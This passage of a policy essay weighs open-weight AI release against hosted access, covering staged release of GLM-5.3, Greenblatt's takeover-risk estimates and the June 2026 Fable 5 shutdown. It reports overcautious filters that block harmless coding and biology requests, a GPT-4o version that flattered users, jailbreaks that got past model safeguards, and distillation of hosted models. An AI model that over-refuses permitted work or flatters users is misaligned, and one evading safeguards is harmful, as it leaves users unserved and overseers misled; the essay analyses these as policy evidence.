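That last cost is the main subject of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 letter that Microsoft organised. By Willison's count, 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which it credits with supporting most of the internet. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying a leading developer for every task. They can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

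The letter also makes the safety argument that if a few companies hold the most capable models, each becomes a single point of failure. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence. It argued that defenders without models they can inspect and run themselves are constrained when speed matters most, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators had run into this problem that month.

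Hosted access is often not enough for researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on them. Some studies, such as one that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, need a model without safety filters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that some safety research, including part of its own work on model transparency, requires model weights. However, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns about publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

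Withholding weights also leaves control with whoever runs the servers. A government may have control too, as when the US restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The British government then began assessing how losing access to leading American models would affect the country, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Kahn's (2026) *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights let users decide for themselves what to use a model for, a decision the developer of a closed model makes alone. But publishing weights only partly addresses the concentration of power. Amodei points out that people still need expensive computers to train and run the models, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce the power of the few companies that supply the hardware.

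Advocates of caution can reply that many of these losses are temporary. Researchers can still study a model's internals a year later, and a developer could publish a hosted model's weights when it retires the model, which would make earlier experiments repeatable. In the meantime, the developer could give the weights to selected researchers.

Releasing withheld weights later would make up for some losses better than others. A model released this year comes too late for a company that needed it to investigate a break-in last year. A year-old model is also of little use to a start-up that needed something close to the best to compete. The concentration of power could be the hardest harm to undo, because the firms that gain from it may also gain influence over whether the weights are ever released.

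A developer may also break its promise to release the weights later, since one that makes money by hosting a model has a reason to keep finding the evidence insufficient. Anyone who defends delay as reversible should therefore say what would end it, such as a date, a test result or the release of an equivalent open model.

### Standards that no test can meet

Another objection is that nobody can prove a model has no dangerous abilities. Testers can show that a model has one by getting it to use it, but a cleverer prompt or further training might always bring out an ability they missed. If publication requires such proof, no capable model will ever qualify, and the standard amounts to a ban, though nobody has to defend it as one. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this problem arises in practice.

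The second part of the objection is that if irreversibility and incomplete evidence were enough to stop publication, they would also stop the publication of microbiology textbooks and security tools. Nobody can recall every copy of a textbook, and no publisher has shown that no reader will misuse one. Metasploit, a tool for testing network security, is free to download and helps attackers as well as defenders.

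A regulator could cause long delays without formally banning anything. David Sacks, the White House adviser, calls the idea of a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. As Kahn reports, Sacks predicts long queues of models awaiting approval and says they would handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn is unconvinced, noting that San Francisco's sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do at the federal level, yet the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. His example is better evidence against the claim that regulation must kill competition than against the complaint about queues, because an AI model loses much of its value in a few months, while a restaurant that opens a few months late can still sell the same food.

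The best answer to the whole objection is to apply the stricter standard only to severe harms specified in advance. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that justify exceptional measures. The model must create more risk than existing tools do. The damage must be severe and large-scale, such as tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible way for the damage to happen, even if it is unlikely. Finally, the harm could be immediate or irreversible once it starts, leaving little time to react.

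A textbook normally fails the first of these conditions, and most uses of Metasploit fail the second. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus might meet all four. Several Forum members, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, also signed the July letter, so some signatories already accept special treatment for a narrow class of harms. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for most misuse, but for an engineered pandemic it would mean waiting for the event that the standard is supposed to prevent.

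Narrowing the standard doesn't answer one part of the objection. Even within the narrow class, developers may still be unable to show that the chance of danger is at most 0.1% if the best available tests can't show that it is below 1%. The standard would then amount to a ban on publishing that class of model, at least until tests or defences improve. That may be the right policy, but advocates should call it a ban and describe a result that would let a developer publish.

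### Accepting large harms for a larger benefit

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, accepts more of the case for caution than most opponents of a stricter standard do. He wrote soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He asks what would happen if models with that ability had open weights.

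He estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have the ability. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase nearer 0.33%, or pandemics worse than COVID-19. He does stress that the average depends heavily on rare, extreme outcomes, including the chance that one well-publicised attack inspires others.

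Valuing each life at \$1 million to \$10 million, Greenblatt estimates the damage at \$100 billion to \$1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are as large, so he would consider the releases harmful on balance if nothing else mattered.

He changes his mind because of a bigger risk. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thinks open weights probably reduce this risk. They let safety researchers outside the companies retrain models freely and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

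A rough calculation shows why this consideration can outweigh so many deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 20% expected loss is 1.6 billion deaths. If a year of open weights caused 100,000 deaths but reduced that expected loss by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. But an equally small increase in the expected loss would add as many deaths. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If this effect even slightly outweighed the reduction, publishing the weights would increase both risks. He believes the balance is favourable but does not try to justify that view fully.

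Despite his estimates, he would not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also considers it aggressive for a company to decide on one alone. His advice is only that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would lose political support. He still wants companies to test their models seriously, keep their safety commitments and remove dangerous virology from the training data. He guesses that removing the data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

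He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous to release openly. The benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

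The best reply is that if most of the benefit comes from safety research, companies could give researchers supervised access to the weights and avoid most of the deaths. This would do less for public awareness, and it depends on companies' willingness to help people who may embarrass them. Greenblatt's position also depends on accurate tests, because it tolerates models that help amateurs but not models that advance weapons research. He concedes that developers may underestimate their models' capabilities. A developer that did so could publish a model that exceeds his limit while believing it was safely within it.

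AI research may also be closer to his limit than it was when he wrote. According to Willison, Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool by August 2026. That doesn't show that its algorithms were improving 1.5 times as fast, but it makes it more urgent to find out whether they were.

### Who profits from each position

Both sides have money at stake. Axios suggests that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when people run more models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both preparing to go public, sell access to closed models, and cheap open alternatives could reduce their profits. The pattern has exceptions, since Google and OpenAI also signed the July letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

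Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily comply with, eliminating start-ups and open models. Amodei denies this. According to Kahn, he told critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to favour proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

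Such exemptions help a small start-up more than they help a company like the maker of Kimi K3, which publishes a model close to the best and would have to take the tests. The charge of regulatory capture would also be stronger against a stricter standard for open weights than against the equal testing that Amodei proposes, because a stricter standard would burden Anthropic's open competitors but not Anthropic. That is a good reason for someone other than a closed developer to set the standard and judge the results. But Anthropic's interest in the standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show that open models are dangerous.

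### The questions that decide between the two cases

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh deaths against cheaper software. Much of it is factual. Casper and colleagues consider it still unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones, and the answer depends on several things that researchers could investigate:

- How much of the harm could attackers do with a rival's model or other existing tools, and how soon would a comparable model appear if a developer withheld its own?
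- How quickly do hosts notice serious misuse, and does ending access stop it?
- How long does misuse of an open model last before defences catch up?
- How often do outsiders with the weights find dangers that the developer missed, and do they find them before attackers do?
- How much of the value to researchers and defenders would survive if they received the weights privately, or a year late?
- How low can the best affordable tests bring the probability that a model has a missed capability?
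- Does outside research on open weights do more to make advanced AI controllable or to make it more capable?

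## The case for staged release

Several questions that divide the two camps are easier to answer once people are using a model. Supporters of staged release therefore want developers to host a model first, watch what happens, and publish the weights later if they find nothing alarming. Researchers and small companies still get the weights eventually, and until then the developer can decide not to publish them. How useful this is depends on what the developer can learn while hosting the model and whether it would really withhold the weights after a bad result.

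### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners use the hosted model | How much specialists can do with it when the host relaxes its filters | What the public will try |
| Anyone can use the hosted model | Which misuse people attempt, which jailbreaks work, which uses nobody expected | What attackers could add by fine-tuning |
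| Selected researchers receive the weights | How easily further training removes refusals or strengthens a dangerous ability | What thousands of less careful people would do with the files |
| The developer publishes a smaller version | How people modify and misuse open weights in practice | Abilities that only the full model has |

Staged release can also give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their employer, Anthropic, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic had no plan to publish the model's weights, but a developer that does plan to publish weights could use the same stage to get software repaired before doing so.

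Public hosting produces the most data, but the data are biased. An attacker who knows that the weights will be out in two weeks has a good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors, so logs that show little misuse are better evidence about careless misusers than about patient ones. Hosting also exposes the public to some risk from the first day, and it cannot replace fine-tuning tests by the developer or trusted outsiders.

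### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai opens the hosted model to paying customers and holds back the weights |
| 17 August | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns about open models with strong cyber skills |
| 27 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash |
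| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 September | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, a technical summary that accompanies the weights, states that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", even though the model has the same base as its predecessor. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best American models, on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can trigger known bugs in real software. It did worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, where the Anthropic model in Z.ai's comparison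 scored 78.0%.

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* lists the protections: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai did not name the partners who took part in the evaluation.

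According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab helped Z.ai find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 third-party software projects before it launched GLM-5.3. This work showed how useful the model could be to defenders, and by implication to attackers, but it didn't test whether the weights were safe to publish.

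The results of the two-week evaluation are much harder to find. In 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news article, Li Zixuan of Z.ai says the company added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The statement gives no findings, and the model card has a long table of benchmark scores but doesn't describe what the evaluators tried, what they found, or what Z.ai changed as a result. In *GLM-5.3*, a German article on the release, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

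In later tests, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If the figures are roughly right, two weeks of hardening did not make the published model hard to misuse.

### Earlier gaps between launch and weights

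When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published two intermediate sizes in May and August, and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

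OpenAI spaced out the releases for safety reasons, which gave it time to learn from each size before publishing the next. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was also much less useful by then, because two recent computer science graduates had published their own model in August, the same size as OpenAI's largest version.

Z.ai also published a smaller model first, but only a day before the full one, which left no time to see what people did with it. The smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was not obviously harmless. Anthropic's researchers later used it to build a working exploit from known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and about \$20 of computing, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

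Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after launching it in July 2026. The delay was nearly as long as Z.ai's, but safety was probably not the reason. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in August that Z.ai was, to the best of his knowledge, the first Chinese developer to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). If he is right, Moonshot gave no such reason for its earlier delay. It could just as well have used the time to prepare a very large model for other people's hardware, or to sell hosted access first. A delay in publishing weights is therefore not evidence of a safety review unless the developer says what it reviewed.

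### Whether two weeks are enough

For a rough comparison, CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after Z.ai released it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities 34 days after the hosted launch, when the weights had been public for 20 days. These intervals include any time before CAISI started work, so a determined team with early access might have been faster. Even so, CAISI, the best-placed outside evaluator in the United States, reported too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

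Two weeks can still be worth taking, because they cost so little. In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, opening a dangerous model did 15 units of harm, and a safe open model brought 1 unit of benefit a year for two years. Waiting two weeks gives up only about 0.035 units of expected benefit. Let $d$ be the share of dangers that the two weeks expose, and $r$ the probability that the developer keeps the weights back after exposing one. The wait then avoids an expected loss of $1.5rd$, so it is worthwhile when

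$$1.5rd > 0.035, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad rd > 0.023$$

A developer that always acts on bad news ($r = 1$) needs only a one-in-43 chance of catching a danger that exists. Specialists should be able to achieve that in two weeks of serious work.

Finding no dangers during a two-week pause is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the pause would expose a tenth of all dangers, finding none lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 9.1%. Lowering it to 1% would require a process that exposes about 91% of dangers. A short pause can therefore be worth taking, but a developer would be wrong to cite it as the reason for publishing.

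Z.ai may have intended GLM-5.3's two-week delay mainly to give defenders time to prepare rather than to uncover missed capabilities, since it already knew about the model's cyber ability on 14 August. In Commey's formal model, such a head start helps only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out.

Z.ai's public ledger of vulnerabilities suggests that two weeks was short for this too. By 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 findings and the rest were still under embargo, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian software company noze. Some of those flaws may already have been fixed, since an embargo only keeps the details private. But ten days later, anyone with enough hardware could run the kind of model that had helped find them.

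### A publication date and the option to refuse

Z.ai's launch post, as noze quotes it, said "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". Some reporters thought the release was conditional. For example, Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) reported that the weights would follow if the safety review ended satisfactorily. The quoted sentence has no such condition, and Z.ai released the weights on schedule.

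Z.ai could still have broken its promise and refused to go ahead, but the promise made refusing harder. Customers were planning around the date, rivals were watching, and a company known for open models would have had to explain why this one was different. These pressures lower $r$. If the two weeks expose a tenth of dangers but the developer would act on only a tenth of those, $rd$ is 0.01 and even this short delay isn't worthwhile.

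Supporters of a fixed release date reasonably argue that it protects people who need the weights from open-ended delay. The developer could satisfy both sides by promising that, on a given day, it will either publish the weights or explain what it found and when it will decide again.

The three releases can't show whether developers would refuse to publish a model, because all three ended in publication. If a developer hosts a model, finds something alarming and never releases its weights, outsiders can't tell it from any other closed developer unless it had announced its plans. Past staged releases will therefore look more like formalities than they were.

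### Revenue from the hosted period

Z.ai also made money by hosting GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company charged \$18 to \$168 a month for subscriptions that included the model and sold API access by the amount of text. No other company could download the model and undercut those prices until 28 August, so a developer with no interest in safety might have chosen the same two-week delay.

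It is less clear that Z.ai profited. According to eWeek, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable" and expected heavier use to increase its losses. Two weeks of exclusive sales is also a small gain when people use a model for months. The suspicion would be much stronger if a developer withheld the weights for a year and reported no tests.

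Earning revenue during a staged release is not an objection to staging if the developer also does the safety work. Income from paid hosting helps the developer afford to wait before releasing the weights, and customers' use produces the logs it hopes to learn from. But that income isn't evidence of caution, so the developer has to show what safety work it did while it waited.

One term in GLM-5.3's licence looks more commercial than protective. A company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review only if its annual revenue exceeds \$10 billion. Cornelißen thinks the clause is aimed at the largest cloud companies. A small host that never checks its customers is exempt, though misuse is more likely there.

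### What would have stopped the release

Z.ai announced no finding that would have made it keep the weights private. The model's cyber scores evidently weren't enough to make it do so, because Z.ai published them on the day it promised to release the weights. Weak safeguards could have been a reason to withhold the weights, but Z.ai must have expected some users to remove the safeguards, because it acknowledged at launch that it would lose control over how people modified the model.

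Z.ai argued in its defence that keeping the model closed would also do harm. It said that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools, rather than a few companies controlling them, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face's investigators had already relied on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Cornelißen adds that attackers gain less than it seems. Even a heavily compressed copy of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and someone who can afford the hardware could already pay for a hosted model. The downloaded copy's advantage is that no provider can block its user, which matters a great deal to attackers whom a host would ban.

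Defenders of publication could also cite Kimi K3's test results, but those evidently didn't carry over to the next open model, GLM-5.3, which came out only weeks later. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models without safeguards did so about 20 times on average. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 56.

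A developer could commit in advance to more specific conditions. It might withhold the weights if vetted testers can use a fine-tuned version of the model to complete attacks that they can't complete with any existing open model. It might also wait until maintainers have fixed the most serious flaws the model found. Outside testers would need permission to publish a summary of their results, without details that would help an attacker. Brockman's warning came eleven days before publication, when Z.ai could still have acted on it. But Z.ai had set no conditions that anyone could use to test his claim, and no outside body was responsible for judging it.

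## Whether a hosted model can really be withdrawn

Anyone who prefers hosting a model to publishing it, whether for two weeks or permanently, relies on the host's ability to switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in a single evening, but under a government order, after officials had spent hours asking it to withdraw them voluntarily. The shutdown also didn't affect anything users had already obtained from the models.

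### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing software flaws.

Amazon resells Anthropic's models and has invested at least \$13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

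Officials spent much of the next day trying to get the model taken down. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls in which Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than one that would remove all the guardrails. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says that the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

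The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m., and about a minute later he got an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The withdrawal was complete four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

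Anthropic also had to remove the models from other companies' platforms. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that at 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Microsoft's cloud service and GitHub's coding assistant also lost Fable 5, and running sessions began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Resale therefore did not noticeably slow the shutdown, though these resellers were large American companies with strong reasons to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* still advised businesses to check whether any supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

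### Anthropic's objections and the return

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that requiring every company to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

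Later tests supported Anthropic on this technique. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a lot at stake in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

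Officials believed they had proof of a danger, and a White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. The officials may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

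Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds it awkward that Anthropic called the model exceptionally dangerous and then said the jailbreak exposed nothing special. The claims are compatible, since the first is about the model without its filters and the second is about what one technique got past them. But finding a small weakness in the filters doesn't rule out a larger one, and officials decided about a day after hearing of the jailbreak.

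On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic cut it off.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that it censored answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.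 It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it.

Restoring access through resellers went less smoothly than ending it. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, tried three routes to the model through AWS on 1 July, and only one worked (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

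If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the order responded to a false alarm, and the two sides were able to reverse the order within three weeks because the model was hosted. A host that can restore a model after a mistaken withdrawal can reasonably act on weak evidence.

### Withdrawal without an order

Hosts therefore ought to be quick to suspend a model while they investigate a warning. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to. Investors had just valued it at \$965 billion, it had filed to go public, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were competing for its customers. Amodei may have sincerely thought the warning trivial, but a company in Anthropic's position has a lot to gain from finding a warning unconvincing. Suspending the model might even have been better for business, since a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if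 Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Smaller withdrawals are easier. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the lab did so quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, also without being ordered to. But ending the Mythos access affected one customer, and the GPT-4o rollback replaced a faulty update with an earlier version of the same product. Withdrawing Fable 5 meant giving up a flagship model three days after launch and conceding that its safeguards might not be good enough.

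Users can also resist a model's withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, though businesses that used the model through the API kept access. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers, who had it within a week. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides.

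OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, not because it thought the model was dangerous. It might have resisted the same protest if it had found a serious safety problem. Still, users rejected a replacement that OpenAI considered better, and the company restored the old model almost at once. A host that suspends a model over an unproven danger, and may be unable to publish the details, should expect a similar reaction.

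Contracts add to the pressure to keep a model available. AWS normally keeps a model for at least 12 months after launch, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and its *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as that model's earliest retirement date. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers note that most agreements with AI providers allow suspension to comply with regulation. A host therefore has a good answer to customers' complaints if the government orders the withdrawal, but may have a weaker one if it acts on its own suspicion, depending on the wording of its contracts.

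Businesses that have built a model into their products cannot always switch to another quickly. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warn that a replacement may need fresh checks against data-handling policies, promises to customers and industry regulations. Few organisations can have depended heavily on Fable 5 after three days. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost it. After a year of use, an overnight shutdown could itself cause serious harm, which the host would have to weigh against the danger it was trying to prevent.

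Shutdowns may also drive customers to models that nobody can shut down. Politicians across Europe responded to the June order by calling for AI that foreign governments could not switch off, and open-weight models are a cheap way to get it.

A developer's interests can delay a withdrawal that the public would want. Suppose that suspending a model for a week after a warning costs its developer \$20 million and, if the warning is real, prevents \$2 billion of harm. Leaving aside users' losses, suspension is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is real is above 1%. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, it gains from suspending the model only if that probability is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, a developer that considers only its own interests leaves the model running.

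The limited record so far suggests that, without an order, a developer will make a small withdrawal on weak evidence but ask for better evidence before a large one. An order can require the large withdrawal sooner, though officials can misjudge a warning too.

### What users and thieves keep

Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a software flaw before 12 June still knew about the flaw afterwards. The host can at least try to trace them. According to GitHub (2026), Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas GitHub's other Claude models operate without data retention. If the host learns of a jailbreak while the records still exist, it can search them for others who used the jailbreak and warn the owners of vulnerable software, perhaps in time to prevent an attack.

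If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the host cannot switch off the stolen copy. Developers do not claim to be safe from the most capable attackers. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and corporate spies but not states that targeted it specifically. One of its measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which gives security staff more time to notice a theft. For example, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second.

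People can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes very few answers are enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked answers from a hosted Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. However, the open model was already good at mathematics, so it probably learned to reason at greater length more than it learned new material.

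Developers have accused competitors of doing this on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a prepared competitor could have started copying Fable 5 in the three days it was public.

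These accusations come from a competitor, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the copies improved. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls it almost certain that distillation let Chinese laboratories close much of the gap with American models, but cites no evidence. It also mentions that, as a countermeasure, Fable 5 at launch slowed down when it detected repeated attempts to train another model on its answers.

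Stolen and distilled copies both run without the host's filters, but theft is worse when a dangerous capability has been missed, because a stolen copy has every ability of the original, including undiscovered ones. A distilled copy has mainly the skills covered by the answers collected from the original, though a hidden ability could still come with a general improvement in, say, programming.

### Degrees of reversibility

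Hosting is therefore reversible to different degrees, depending on what the host wants to undo.

| What the host wants to undo | What withdrawal achieves | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ends it almost completely within hours, once the host decides to act | Procedures agreed in advance with resellers |
| Knowledge users have gained | Nothing, though it stops them learning more | Logs, and warnings to likely victims |
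| Stolen or distilled copies | Nothing for existing copies, though it stops further distillation | Better security and limits on bulk collection |
| Dependence | Forces customers to switch, at a cost that grows the longer they have used the model | Notice, and a replacement they have already tested |

These limits reduce hosting's safety advantage over publishing the weights but don't eliminate it. In the earlier slow-harm example, the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% if the host always stopped the misuse after five weeks, and 4.9% if the weights were open.

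If the host hesitates half the time and leaves the model up for a year, the average risk of hosting rises to about 0.55%, and publishing is only nine times as dangerous. If the host always withdraws the model promptly but there is a 5% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at the start, the risk is about 0.34%, and publishing is 14 times as dangerous. With both problems, the risk is about 0.76%, and publishing is still six times as dangerous.

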